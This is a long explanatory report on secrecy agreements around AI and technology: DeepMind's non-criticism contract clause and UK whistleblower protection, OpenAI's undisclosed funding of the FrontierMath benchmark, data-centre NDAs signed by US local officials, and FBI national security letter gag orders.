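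The DeepMind ban was much easier to uncover than OpenAI's. OpenAI staff who had seen their ban could not mention it, whereas DeepMind employees had the contract and, as far as anyone has reported, could have talked about it. Once Liguori had spoken, anyone who had kept a copy could check for the ban in a few minutes.

A clause also can't deter people who don't know about it, so DeepMind's contract may have done less to keep former staff silent than OpenAI's did. Publicity could even have made things worse for a while by telling people about a ban they had been unknowingly ignoring. But some employees plainly did know. On 21 October, nearly two weeks before the Post's report, the AI researcher Andreas Kirsch shared a post saying that staff were afraid to speak about AI safety and the use of AI in war because their contracts prohibited public criticism. It is unclear how many had known all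 along and how many found out that autumn.

Nobody has published the contract, so it may also contain a secrecy term that has not been reported. Employment contracts often define confidential information broadly, and a broad enough definition could cover the contract's own terms without mentioning them. Even without such a definition, the ban on criticism could discourage employees from disclosing it. A cautious employee might hesitate to say publicly that Google had banned her from criticising it for life, because the statement is itself unflattering to Google.

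The number of people bound is unknown too. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an article about a forthcoming vote on union representation, puts the London workforce at about 1,200. That figure gives only a sense of scale, because some of those employees will have the newer contract and it excludes former employees who signed the old one. The public record also doesn't show when Google introduced the clause, whether it appears in contracts outside Britain, what counts as criticism, or whether the text makes an exception for whistleblowing.

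### What British law lets them say

British law makes that last exception whether or not the contract does. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer "in so far as it purports to preclude" a protected disclosure. The section covers former workers as well as current ones. Parliament added it in 1998 as part of a law on whistleblowing.

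The phrase "in so far as" means that section 43J removes only the clause's effect on protected disclosures. A lifetime ban on criticism still applies to anything outside the definition of a protected disclosure, which covers both what the person says and whom she says it to.

The first part requires the worker to disclose information and to reasonably believe both that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. These include crimes, breaches of a legal obligation, miscarriages of justice, danger to someone's health or safety, damage to the environment and the deliberate concealment of any of these. Sexual harassment has also been expressly included since April 2026. The events can take place anywhere in the world. The worker can be wrong, provided her belief was reasonable, but she loses the protection if she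 commits a crime by making the disclosure, so staff who handle classified work would have to take particular care.

Opinions alone do not qualify for whistleblower protection. In *Cavendish Munro v Geduld*, the Employment Appeal Tribunal gave the example of a nurse who tells managers that the hospital's wards have not been cleaned for two weeks. That nurse is giving information, while one who says only that the hospital is breaking its health and safety duties is making an allegation. The Court of Appeal later warned in *Kilraine v Wandsworth* against treating the two as strictly separate, since one statement can be both, but it still required enough specific facts to show the wrongdoing.

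Liguori told Ette Media that she was "so disgusted by Google", an opinion that section 43J probably doesn't protect. She also said that Google had received warnings, from inside the company and from an outside consultancy, that Project Nimbus could facilitate human rights violations, and had been advised not to supply AI tools. That is a factual claim about danger to people, and a tribunal might well accept it as qualifying information.

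It would then have to consider whom she told. The law most readily protects reports to the employer or a legal adviser. A report to an official regulator on a government list must concern a matter within that regulator's remit, and the worker must reasonably believe that what she says is substantially true. Disclosures to the press or the public are the hardest to protect. The worker must believe the information is substantially true and must not be acting for personal gain, and going public must be reasonable in all the circumstances. Unless the failure is exceptionally serious, she must also have already raised the matter with her employer or a regulator, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. Liguori described failed attempts to get answers from executives, which might count as having raised the matter, depending on what she told them.

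These rules are poorly suited to warnings about future AI systems. The Act covers danger that has happened, is happening or is "likely" to happen. In *Kraus v Penna*, a case about a consultant who had warned that planned redundancies could break employment law, the appeal tribunal held that "likely" means probable, or more probable than not. The tribunal was interpreting the part of the list on legal obligations, but the part on health and safety uses the same word. If a researcher believes that her employer's next model has a one-in-twenty chance of causing a disaster, most people would want to hear from her, but on this reading the Act may not cover her warning.

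She would do better to describe a specific failure that has already happened, such as a legally required safety test that the company skipped. But many of AI developers' safety promises are voluntary, and breaking one does not necessarily breach a legal obligation. This leaves much serious criticism unprotected. An engineer who thinks that her company is moving too fast, or that it should not sell to armies, is making a political argument and may have no wrongdoing to report.

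Section 43J imposes no penalty on an employer that writes too broad a term and does not require the employer to correct it. The void part therefore stays in the contract and looks the same as the valid part. Before she speaks, a worker has to decide for herself whether a tribunal would later agree that her disclosure was protected. Many will prefer to say nothing, and that silence may be the main effect of the old DeepMind clause.

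### Newer limits on NDAs

Parliament has since restricted secrecy agreements in two further areas, neither closely related to AI. Section 17 of the Victims and Prisoners Act 2024 protects victims of crime in England and Wales, and people who reasonably believe they are victims. It applies to agreements signed on or after 1 October 2025. An agreement cannot stop them from telling certain people about the crime, including the police, lawyers, regulators, health professionals, victim support services and close family. Journalists are not on the list. Later in October 2025, the government proposed an amendment to its Victims and Courts Bill that would let victims and direct witnesses speak about the crime more generally.

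The other reform, in the Employment Rights Act 2025, covers harassment and discrimination at work. It voids any term between an employer and a worker that would stop the worker from making allegations about such treatment, whether of herself or a colleague, or about how the employer responded. It doesn't limit whom she can tell, so she could go to a newspaper. The Act became law in December 2025, but this part takes effect only when ministers bring it into force. They can also exempt agreements that meet conditions they set, so complainants who want confidentiality may still be able to agree to it.

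Both reforms free people to talk about a kind of wrong that somebody has suffered. The second could help a DeepMind engineer who suffered harassment, but not one who wanted to criticise a military contract or a rushed model release. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive who is herself under a gag, has called for a wider British ban. Without one, staff on the old DeepMind contracts depend on section 43J for their most serious warnings, and on Google's word for anything else they might want to say after they leave.

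## Secrecy terms that bind outsiders: benchmark makers and local governments

AI developers also put secrecy terms in contracts with people who don't work for them, including some whose job is to inform the public. In 2024 OpenAI paid a research institute to write a mathematics test for AI models, under a contract that barred the institute from naming its sponsor. Companies that build data centres have asked mayors, councillors and state legislators across the United States to sign NDAs before hearing what the companies plan to build.

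### The sponsor of FrontierMath

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare AI models. They learn little from it if a model has already seen the answers. In November 2024, Epoch AI, an institute that measures progress in AI, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of new, unpublished problems that could take a specialist hours or days to solve. The best models solved about 2 per cent of them. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. They signed NDAs covering the questions, and Epoch told them not to discuss the problems by email.

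On 20 December OpenAI announced a new model, o3, which scored 25.2 per cent on Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports. The same day, Epoch posted a fifth version of its FrontierMath paper on the preprint site arXiv. In it, Epoch thanked OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark", which the first four versions had not mentioned.

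The site keeps old versions, so anyone could compare them. In January 2025 an Epoch contractor published the comparison in a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, and guessed from the timing that Epoch had agreed to stay quiet until o3 was out. One reader reasonably objected that "support" need not mean money. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, confirmed in a reply that the contract had "specifically prevented us from disclosing information about the funding source" and had also kept Epoch from revealing OpenAI's access to the data. He apologised, as Fortune (2025) reported, and said Epoch should have negotiated harder.

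Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later gave a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the solutions as well as the questions, except for a planned set of 50. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it could not show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before the November launch and received shortly before the o3 announcement.

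The contract did let Epoch tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work, but not which one. Epoch told only some of them. The contract therefore explains why contributors never heard OpenAI's name, but not why many didn't know that any AI company was involved. Epoch was responsible for that second failure, and more or less admitted it. This mattered because some contributors probably thought they were helping to build a warning system for dangerous abilities, and might have refused to write test questions for a developer.

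The restriction nearly concealed itself, because Epoch could not tell the public about the partnership and so could not explain the gap in its own acknowledgements. It might have been allowed to say that it had a sponsor it couldn't name, though it never did. One participant in the forum discussion proposed that Epoch answer future questions, such as whether it had any undisclosed funder, with "yes", "no" or "can't reply". A "can't reply" in November 2024 would have been enough to make readers careful.

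### What readers of the first o3 score could not know

A very attentive reader on 20 December could have found the new line of thanks. But she could not have learned that OpenAI owned the test and held the answers, because Epoch left that out of its December announcement. She also could not have known that OpenAI's only promise not to train its models on the problems was verbal.

Several forum participants wanted that promise in writing. A mathematician who had contributed problems replied that a written version wouldn't be very reassuring either, since outsiders could not check it and developers often fail to notice what they are training on. A subtler worry is that a developer with its own copy of a test can try many small changes to a model and keep whichever ones raise the score, which competitors without a copy cannot do. An OpenAI researcher said publicly that the company had not used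 FrontierMath data to guide o3's development at all. If that is right, OpenAI did not use the test this way for o3.

The usual safeguard is a holdout set, a group of problems that the developer doesn't see. Besiroglu's reply read as though one already existed. At about the same time, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that the institute was still developing it and had not yet verified OpenAI's score. Under the final arrangement, OpenAI would receive the 50 holdout questions but not their solutions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that this was not a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen in advance. His objection has some merit, although solving 50 problems this hard would take experts a lot of time.

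None of this shows that OpenAI cheated, and Glazer personally thought the score was legitimate. The released o3 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it in April 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. But the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December, and Epoch had changed the problem set, so the drop is weak evidence of anything improper. The benchmark also had errors in 42 per cent of its problems, which no disclosure would have revealed at the time. Epoch released a new version in June 2026 to deal with them.

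### What evaluators now disclose

In January 2025, Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. The benchmark's current page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, states that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists donations of $70,000 or more. For a newer benchmark made up of unsolved problems, Epoch kept sole ownership and offers to sell anyone access to the programs that check the answers. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* discloses that OpenAI was the only buyer when that benchmark launched in July 2026.

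Such lists leave out sponsors whose contracts require secrecy. If Epoch signed another agreement like the one in 2024, the sponsor's name would be missing and readers would not notice. Epoch's promise to publish its sponsors therefore works only if it turns down money that comes with a secrecy term.

Organisations that test models before release have even less bargaining power, because only the developer can give them access. In a note in its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR said that it did the work under an NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report. Readers therefore know that OpenAI could have had material removed, but not whether it did.

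### What local officials sign

AI models run in data centres, warehouse-sized buildings full of computers that use a lot of electricity and often a lot of water. A developer usually needs a local government to rezone land, supply water or grant a tax break, and it often asks officials to sign an NDA before discussing the project. For *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans*, published by NBC News, Kainz (2025) reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states. In most of them, local officials had signed NDAs and were dealing with what appeared to be shell companies, which can hide the owner's identity.

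The wording tends to be broad. Uphaus's *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies* reports that Amazon's agreements with two Virginia localities cover "all nonpublic information relating to Amazon" that the company marks as confidential or that "reasonably should be considered as confidential". A cautious official will treat nearly everything as covered.

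An agreement in Beaver Dam, a Wisconsin city of 16,000 people, went further by barring disclosure of even "the existence of the project". The city's development corporation signed the NDA in December 2023 with an unknown firm called Balloonist LLC. The document mentioned neither a data centre nor Meta, the company behind the plan. Wisconsin Watch's *At least 4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals for billion-dollar data centers* reports that the city council then voted 12–0 for a preliminary agreement with a second shell company and later created a special tax district. The agendas and minutes for both decisions didn't mention a data centre. The corporation announced a "potential data center project" 14 months after signing the NDA, and Meta confirmed its part in December 2025.

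Louisiana's state agreements bar officials from naming the company, so they use code names such as "Project Gondor". But the agreements themselves do not seem to be secret. Type Investigations' *A muzzle on elected officials* (2026) reports that the state's economic development secretary, Susan Bourgeois, told reporters who asked about particular code names that NDAs prevented her from answering. This is typical of the reported cases, in which the developer's name or the whole project is secret but the NDA's existence is not, at least on paper. Being able to learn of an NDA helps a resident little if she doesn't know what to ask. Abigail Whittington of Shreveport heard a rumour of a data centre in November 2025 and asked her mayor and state legislators about it. None of them gave her an answer, and all had signed NDAs. In February the governor announced a $12 billion Amazon project.

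Some officials don't know that they are bound. Matt Heinz, an elected supervisor in Pima County, Arizona, told Kainz that he learned he was bound when a developer's spokesperson called to accuse him of breaking the agreement by talking to a newspaper.

Many of the firms that build data centres have themselves signed NDAs with the technology companies that will use them. In Limerick Township, Pennsylvania, the lawyer for a proposed site told officials that he was "not at liberty to disclose" who might occupy it. A state senator accuses the project's representative of hiding behind an NDA. The lawyer says that several companies are interested but has not said whether there is an NDA, according to Huangpu (2026), in *Data center developers are pushing Pa. government officials to sign secrecy agreements*. The township therefore cannot tell whether an NDA is the reason for his silence.

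### Finding the agreements through records requests

American states have freedom-of-information laws that let people request documents from public bodies, which makes it harder for local governments to keep secrets. An NDA signed by a county is normally one of the county's records, so a requester can ask for all such agreements without knowing whether any exist. People can't use these laws to request the exit papers of a private AI company.

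Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington in Virginia, used these requests to measure how common the agreements are. His students began around Fredericksburg, where they had failed to find basic facts such as how much energy planned data centres would use. Six local governments sent them NDAs. One county was still preparing its answer and another was "largely unresponsive". Two of the counties sent an agreement that didn't identify the company. The name was blacked out in one, and the other used only "The Company".

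Bonds and a student, Viktor Newby, then sent requests to every Virginia locality with an existing or proposed data centre. They found that 25 of 31 had at least one NDA with a data-centre company, according to the University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*. Fredericksburg Free Press' *UMW's Bonds to receive award from Virginia Coalition for Open Government* (2026) gives 31 of 35 without explaining the difference. The study counted localities, though news reports often describe the result as a share of projects. One locality may have several projects and agreements.

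Bonds believes the true figure is higher, because a locality might define its records in a way that leaves out an NDA. The figure could also be too high, because Amazon also builds distribution warehouses, and the students noted that some of its agreements may have concerned those. Even so, the figure is much better than anything available for employment contracts.

Reporters have used the same method elsewhere. Huangpu's requests turned up at least eight NDAs in Pennsylvania, including one between Amazon and a member of the governor's cabinet. In Louisiana, records showed that at least 50 public officials had signed such agreements with the state's development agency since early 2024, but no elected official had signed one in the previous governor's last four years. Wisconsin Watch found NDAs in four of the seven communities with major projects. Communities without NDAs were not always open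 either. In the village of DeForest, which the outlet counts among the other three, staff worked with a developer for seven months before announcing the proposal.

Public bodies can refuse requests for records. In Mason County, Kentucky, a resident and NBC News each asked for documents about a planned data centre and lost on appeal, because state law exempts records about where a business may locate if nobody has yet made its interest public. The company can therefore extend the exemption by staying silent. Many NDAs also require the local government to disclose as little as the law allows and to warn the company beforehand, in time for it to object.

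Persistence sometimes gets records released. Orange County, Virginia, withheld two NDAs on its lawyer's advice until its elected board ordered their full release. Bonds took two other counties to court for water and electricity records, and both relented before a hearing. But released contracts may still have key facts redacted. WVTF's *Data center water fight spotlights non-disclosure agreements* (2026) reports that a water authority in western Virginia released its agreements to supply a Google site but blacked out the amount of water.

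The wording of the request also matters. Someone who asked Beaver Dam for "NDAs with data-centre developers" might have received nothing, because the Balloonist agreement referred only to a "project" and a separate development corporation had signed it. A request to every related body for all NDAs with private companies is more likely to find such an agreement.

Larry Padora, who chairs a county board in Pennsylvania, signed an NDA after the county's lawyer told him it was pointless because the state's records law would override it. Padora says the NDA did not change his behaviour at all, but he also says he kept Amazon's name to himself until the announcement. The NDA may have had some effect on him even though the lawyer thought it was unenforceable.

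### The developers' case for secrecy

The reason developers give most openly for secrecy is the price of land. A data-centre company can usually pay more than other buyers, so a seller who learns the buyer's identity will ask for more. An executive at the payments company Visa made this point at an industry event, according to Bisnow's *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret*. But the money the company saves comes from a landowner, who is often a constituent of the official keeping the secret. This reason also no longer applies once the company has bought the land.

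The other standard argument for secrecy is competition. Developers don't want rivals to see where they are expanding, and a company comparing several states doesn't want one to learn what another has offered. Pat Garofalo of the American Economic Liberties Project, a group critical of corporate power, replies that keeping offers secret works against the public. In 2018 Amazon made every city and state competing for its second headquarters sign an NDA, and he says the offers reached billions of dollars because no government knew what the others were doing. University libraries had the same problem when they paid secret prices for journals.

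Wes Cummins, who runs the developer Applied Digital, says his company uses NDAs because its shares trade publicly, and an official who knows about an unannounced site could break insider-trading rules without realising it. This reason no longer applies once the company announces the site. Cummins told Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) that he would love to stop using NDAs because the practice "just feels sneaky to people".

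Bourgeois argues that NDAs make government more open, because companies will let more officials into the talks if those officials have signed. The experience of Craig High, a township supervisor in Pennsylvania, lends this some support. He refused to sign, never got his meeting, and learned months later that the company was planning a data centre. But officials who sign cannot pass on what they hear, so the extra openness extends only to them.

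Some projects have gone ahead without NDAs. West Feliciana Parish in Louisiana is getting a $10 billion data centre, and its president, Kenny Havard, chose not to use them. The parish published the water, power and land agreements on its website, along with the final deal. Residents still worry about noise and water. One case doesn't show that every company would accept this openness, but it is evidence against Bourgeois's claim that her department's work "just doesn't happen" without NDAs.

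Developers have also begun to lose projects because of secrecy. In Saint Charles, Missouri, a developer refused for months to let the mayor share details, thousands of residents organised against the plan, and its backers withdrew. In March 2026 Microsoft said it would stop using NDAs with local governments. Google, Amazon and Meta declined to make the same promise when Ohio legislators asked about it.

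### State bills and laws

Legislators in more than a dozen states have introduced bills against data-centre NDAs, but only Delaware's legislature had passed a transparency measure by 21 August 2026, according to *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026). Business groups have opposed the bills. California has banned a related practice, NDAs signed by state legislators.

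Progress in restricting NDAs on data-centre projects has been partial. In August 2026 Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro banned them for the agencies he oversees, but the ban does not cover the counties and townships that decide on zoning. The state's House of Representatives voted 171–31 to reserve a tax exemption for data centres that pledge not to use NDAs, but the Senate had not acted on it by late August. A Wisconsin bill would have banned the agreements except to protect trade secrets, and would have stopped local governments from approving any project that broke the ban. It failed in March, according to BillTrack50. North Dakota's governor objected that a ban would put the state-owned bank in an awkward position when industrial companies apply for loans, News From The States reported in September.

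The Utah Legislature's *Data Center Non Disclosure Amendments* (2026) came closest to solving the problem of detection. The bill would have voided the NDAs and required governments to publish any they signed anyway. Without a duty to publish, residents would have to guess that a forbidden NDA exists before they could challenge it. Governments would have had 30 days to post an agreement online, and residents could have sued to enforce the duty, according to a summary by the Better Utah Institute. The bill died in a Senate committee when the session ended.

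After its own dispute, Pima County reached a compromise: its supervisors voted that NDAs should end 90 days before any county body votes on a project. Developers can still keep their plans quiet while they look for land, and officials can answer residents' questions during the three months before a vote.

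## National security letters

A records request can reveal an NDA that a county has signed, but it is little use against a national security letter (NSL). An NSL is an FBI demand for customer records that needs no judge's prior approval. It usually comes with a gag order that forbids the recipient to reveal that the letter exists. The gag is therefore self-concealing, but the state imposes it, and courts judge it by different rules from a private contract. Recipients have challenged these gags in court since 2004, and much of the litigation has been about how people can challenge an order that they are forbidden to admit receiving.

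### What the FBI can ask for

The FBI's director, the head of a field office, or a headquarters official ranked deputy assistant director or higher can issue a national security letter. For letters to phone and internet companies, the power comes from section 2709 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records*. The letter must identify a particular person, account or phone number, and the official must certify that the records are relevant to an authorised investigation into international terrorism or spying. An investigation of an American can't be based solely on activity protected by the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech.

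The company then has to hand over the customer's name, address, length of service and call billing records. The FBI can't use an NSL to read messages or listen to calls. The statute also mentions "electronic communication transactional records", a vague phrase that the FBI has used to ask for much more. Separate laws let the FBI send similar letters to banks and credit agencies.

Since 2006 the gag has applied only if a senior official separately certifies that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's life or safety, or interfere with diplomatic relations or a criminal, counterterrorism or counterintelligence investigation. The recipient may still tell the people needed to carry out the request, a lawyer, and anyone else the FBI approves, but the gag then binds them too. The FBI can ask whom the recipient has told, but it can't demand the lawyer's name. Breaking the gag to obstruct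 an investigation can bring up to five years in prison.

In principle, the FBI decides case by case whether a letter needs a gag. But when the Justice Department's Inspector General examined a sample of letters from 2006, 97 per cent had one.

The FBI issued 8,865 letters in 2025, down from 10,854 in 2024, according to the 2026 edition of the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* and the edition before it, both from ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies. One letter can ask about several accounts, so the 2025 letters contained 29,203 requests. The Justice Department (2026) reported to Congress that 7,519 of these requests concerned 1,962 Americans and 14,004 concerned 3,819 foreigners. The rest sought only basic subscriber details, often for people whose nationality the FBI didn't know. The counts of people may be slightly too high, because the FBI counts someone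 twice if two letters spell the name differently.

### John Doe and the librarians

In February 2004 the FBI delivered a letter to Calyx Internet Access, a small New York internet provider, asking for records connected with one email address. The law at that time forbade the company to tell "any person" about the letter, with no exception for lawyers and no procedure for challenging the ban. Nicholas Merrill, the company's president, went to the American Civil Liberties Union anyway, and that April he sued the government under the name John Doe.

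The district judge, Victor Marrero, ruled for Merrill the same year. He held that the letters allowed searches practically immune from court review and that the permanent gag violated the First Amendment. The government appealed, and Merrill had to stay silent in the meantime.

A second case began in 2005, when the FBI sent a letter to Library Connection, a consortium of Connecticut libraries. Four librarians sued, also anonymously. They had to watch a hearing over a video link from another courthouse, because anyone who saw them in the courtroom could have guessed who they were. A judge found that the gag probably violated the First Amendment, but it stayed in force during the appeal. Congress was then debating whether to renew the Patriot Act, the 2001 law that had widened the FBI's power to send these letters. The librarians were among the very few people outside government who could have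 described receiving one, but the gag barred them from testifying. In April 2006, about a month after the renewal became law, the government dropped its objection to naming them.

That renewal did let recipients challenge the gag in court, but they had to bring the case themselves, and a judge could lift the gag only on finding "no reason to believe" that disclosure might do harm. If a sufficiently senior official certified that disclosure might endanger national security or diplomatic relations, the judge had to treat the certification as conclusive unless the official had acted in bad faith.

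In November 2006 the FBI gave up its demand for Merrill's records but still barred him from mentioning it. In an anonymous newspaper article the following year, he wrote that he couldn't tell his girlfriend where he was going when he went to see his lawyers.

### Prior restraint and the burden of going to court

In American law, a prior restraint is a government measure that forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts start from a heavy presumption against such measures. When the state punishes speech afterwards, the public has at least heard it and can judge whether the punishment was fair, but a prior restraint that works hides the speech people would need to hear to judge whether the restraint was fair.

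Courts don't forbid prior restraints altogether. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about a state board that licensed films, the Supreme Court set out three safeguards. A ban that comes before any court review may last only briefly, the review must be quick, and the censor must go to court and prove that the ban is justified. A law that singles out speech by its content must also usually survive strict scrutiny, so the government has to show a compelling reason for the restriction and draw it no wider than that reason requires.

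Merrill's case reached the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and Connecticut, after Judge Marrero struck down the amended law as well. In *John Doe Inc., et al. v. Mukasey, et al* (2008), the government compared a gagged company to a grand jury witness, who also learns secrets only by taking part in an official inquiry. The judges didn't accept the comparison, because grand juries need secrecy by their nature while an NSL may or may not, and because Merrill's company had had no relevant dealings with the government until the FBI's letter arrived.

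The government also said it could not file a lawsuit for each of the more than 40,000 requests it had made in 2005, and that most recipients did not want to speak anyway. Perhaps three had ever challenged a gag. The Second Circuit treated the recipients' lack of interest as an argument against the government's position. A businessman refused a licence he needs to open has every reason to sue, but a phone company loses nothing by keeping quiet about an NSL and has "little if any incentive" to go to court. If judicial review depends on such companies suing, judges will review hardly any gags.

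To limit the number of lawsuits, the judges proposed what they called reciprocal notice. The recipient would have about ten days to tell the government that it objected to the gag. The government would then have about 30 days to go to court, and the court about 60 to decide. A recipient that didn't object would remain gagged.

The court also struck out the rule that made an official's certification conclusive, since it would "reduce strict scrutiny to no scrutiny" in almost every case. The government would have to show a good reason to expect harm and give some explanation that a judge could assess, in private if necessary. But the court left the power to gag in place, and remarked that a reasonable likelihood of harm connected with terrorism or spying would virtually always outweigh a company's interest in announcing that it had received a letter. The government decided not to take the case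 to the Supreme Court, according to *Obama Administration Will Not Ask Supreme Court To Take Up National Security*, a press release from the NYCLU, the New York branch of Merrill's legal team.

Merrill got little out of the ruling at first. His case went back to Judge Marrero, who had to decide whether the government was "justified in continuing to require nondisclosure", as the Southern District of New York's *Doe v. Holder* puts it. In 2009 he decided that it was. A settlement in 2010 let Merrill give his name, and in 2015 the judge lifted what remained of the gag. Merrill could not reveal until then that the FBI had wanted a customer's web browsing history and online purchases, among other things. Nearly twelve years had passed, and for most of that time nobody outside the case could discuss whether the statute allowed such a request.

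### The 2015 law and the Ninth Circuit

Congress wrote the reciprocal notice procedure into law in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. A recipient may petition a court or notify the government, which then has 30 days to apply for a nondisclosure order. The U.S. Code's *Judicial review of requests for information* requires the application to contain "a statement of specific facts", and an official's word is no longer conclusive. The judge must still issue the order if there is "reason to believe" that disclosure may cause one of the listed harms. The gag stays in force during the case, the judge closes the hearing as far as secrecy requires, and the government can show the judge classified evidence that the recipient never sees.

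Two more recipients, who were eventually able to identify themselves as the phone company CREDO Mobile and the internet firm Cloudflare, had meanwhile been fighting in California. A district judge ruled the old scheme unconstitutional in 2013 but upheld the new one after the 2015 changes. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with her in 2017. Its current opinion, *In re National Security Letter* (2022), is an amended version of that decision.

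The judges accepted that the gag restricts speech by its content and has to pass strict scrutiny. They held that it passes because national security is a compelling reason, a senior official has to certify a likely harm in each case, and any recipient can have a judge review the result. The opinion is less definite about prior restraint. It treats the gag as more like official confidentiality rules than film censorship, and so doubts that the *Freedman* safeguards apply, but finds that the 2015 law provides them anyway. Chief Judge Mary Murguia wrote separately that the gag is a prior restraint. The difference did not affect this case, but it could matter a great deal if Congress removed one of the safeguards.

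CREDO and Cloudflare argued that a right to judicial review is worth little if almost nobody uses it. The Ninth Circuit considered this irrelevant because a recipient can request review with one short letter. The court is right that asking is easy, but the Second Circuit had been concerned with whether recipients have a motive to ask. The customer whose records the FBI took has the strongest reason to object, and the gag keeps the customer from finding out.

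In 2011 the FBI sent three letters to a company whose name is still secret, each with a gag of indefinite length. The company first asked for review in 2018. It didn't dispute that secrecy was still necessary, but it wanted the court to set a date for another review. The Ninth Circuit refused to require this in *Merrick Garland v. Under Seal* (2022) because the company could ask for a new review at any time. The gags therefore continue to bind the company "unless and until the Government informs it otherwise".

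Some companies routinely ask for court review of these gags. Automattic, which runs the blogging service WordPress.com, says in *National Security*, a page of its transparency report, that its policy is to demand it for every gag attached to an NSL. If more firms did the same, the government would have to justify far more gags to a judge, at very little cost to the firms.

### The government's case for secrecy

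The argument for a gag during an investigation is strong. A suspect who learns that the FBI has asked for his phone records can change phones, warn his contacts, destroy evidence or leave the country. Even if a small company announced only that it had received an NSL, that might alert him, particularly if he knew that few of its other customers would interest the FBI. Investigators often send these letters early, before they know who is dangerous, so they can't always say exactly what harm disclosure would do.

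The same reasoning is weaker once an investigation has ended. It may still hold if the case involved an informant or a foreign government, but a general rule of silence would then protect the FBI from criticism as well as its sources. This concern is real because the Inspector General reported in 2007 that the FBI had used NSLs in ways that violated the statutes, the Attorney General's guidelines and its own policies. Gagged recipients could not have reported these violations publicly, and the Inspector General found them by going through the FBI's files.

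### How often gags end

Under procedures it adopted in 2015, the FBI reviews a gag three years after the investigation began and again when the investigation closes. It must end the gag unless the legal grounds for it still exist. An investigation that closes within three years gets only one review, and no investigation gets more than two. If the FBI keeps the gag after the last review, the gag can last indefinitely unless the recipient goes to court.

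ODNI's annual reports give the number of letters but not the number of gags that the FBI has lifted. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that represented CREDO and Cloudflare, obtained partial figures through a records request. The figures show that the FBI had reviewed 11,874 gags by September 2017, and the files released in 2019 covered about 750 that it had ended. The two counts may not cover exactly the same set of gags, but they suggest that the FBI kept the great majority in place after review.

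The public sees even fewer letters than that. For *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters*, Bellon, Haller and colleagues (2024) gathered every letter they could find on company websites. Companies had published only 0.3 per cent of the letters issued from 2015 to 2020. The share of gags lifted may be higher, since a company that is free to publish a letter may not bother. All but two of the letters they found were published after the 2015 law, so the reform did have some effect.

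Bellon and colleagues also checked whether the official statistics agreed. For 2021, ODNI had reported 39,214 requests and the Justice Department 31,825. ODNI's figure was wrong by more than 7,000, and apparently nobody had noticed until the researchers wrote to the office. The Justice Department had swapped two digits in its 2019 figure. Neither mistake suggests concealment, but published totals do little to guard against abuse if no outsider compares them.

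The FBI leaves file numbers visible in the released letters. The numbers rise steadily over time, so a few dozen letters are enough to estimate how quickly the FBI is opening new files. They rise faster than the official count of letters issued. The FBI may be preparing letters that it never sends, which would explain the gap. The researchers could not determine from outside whether this is the case, and ODNI declined to comment on a related puzzle in the data.

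### What a band of 0 to 499 hides

The 2015 law also lets companies publish how many NSLs they receive, but only as a band, such as 0 to 499 for each half-year. A company that receives three letters in the first half of a year and 480 in the second would publish "0–499" both times. A company that received 499 in each half of 2025 would have accounted for more than a tenth of all the letters the FBI issued that year, but its report would have looked the same as that of a company that received one.

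A company that has never received a national security letter may say so, and 13 of the 41 companies with usable reports in the study by Bellon and colleagues did. Most of the others reported the lowest band available. Only Google, Apple and large phone companies reported higher bands. Warrant canaries rely on the fact that a company can no longer say it has received no letters once the first one arrives.

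The law also lets companies report in narrower bands, but only if they count their NSLs together with orders from the secret court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance. Readers then get a more precise total but cannot tell how many of the orders were NSLs.

In 2014 Twitter sued the Justice Department for permission to publish exact figures, including zeros, instead of bands. The government replied that hostile states and terrorist groups could use exact figures to learn which services the FBI was watching and when its attention moved, and then choose safer services. A district judge read a classified statement making this argument and dismissed the case in 2020. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in January 2024.

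The government's argument is most convincing for a small service whose count goes from zero to one. It is harder to see what a terrorist would learn if a company with hundreds of millions of users reported 412 letters instead of "0–499". But classified evidence persuaded the judges, and because Twitter's lawyers could not test it, outsiders can't judge how strong it was.

### What AI companies report

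Google has published bands for the number of NSLs it received going back to 2009, and it posts letters once the FBI has lifted the gag. Bellon and colleagues counted 272 posted letters, six times as many as from Apple, the next largest publisher. The bands cover Google as a whole, so a reader can't tell whether the FBI has ever asked about a user of Gemini, Google's AI model, as opposed to a Gmail user.

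OpenAI and Anthropic also publish regular reports on government requests for user data. They can give exact counts of ordinary subpoenas and search warrants, but the rules on bands apply to them as they do to Google. A flat statement from either company that it had never received an NSL would be informative, but a reader would learn very little from a band that starts at zero or a report that omits national security requests.

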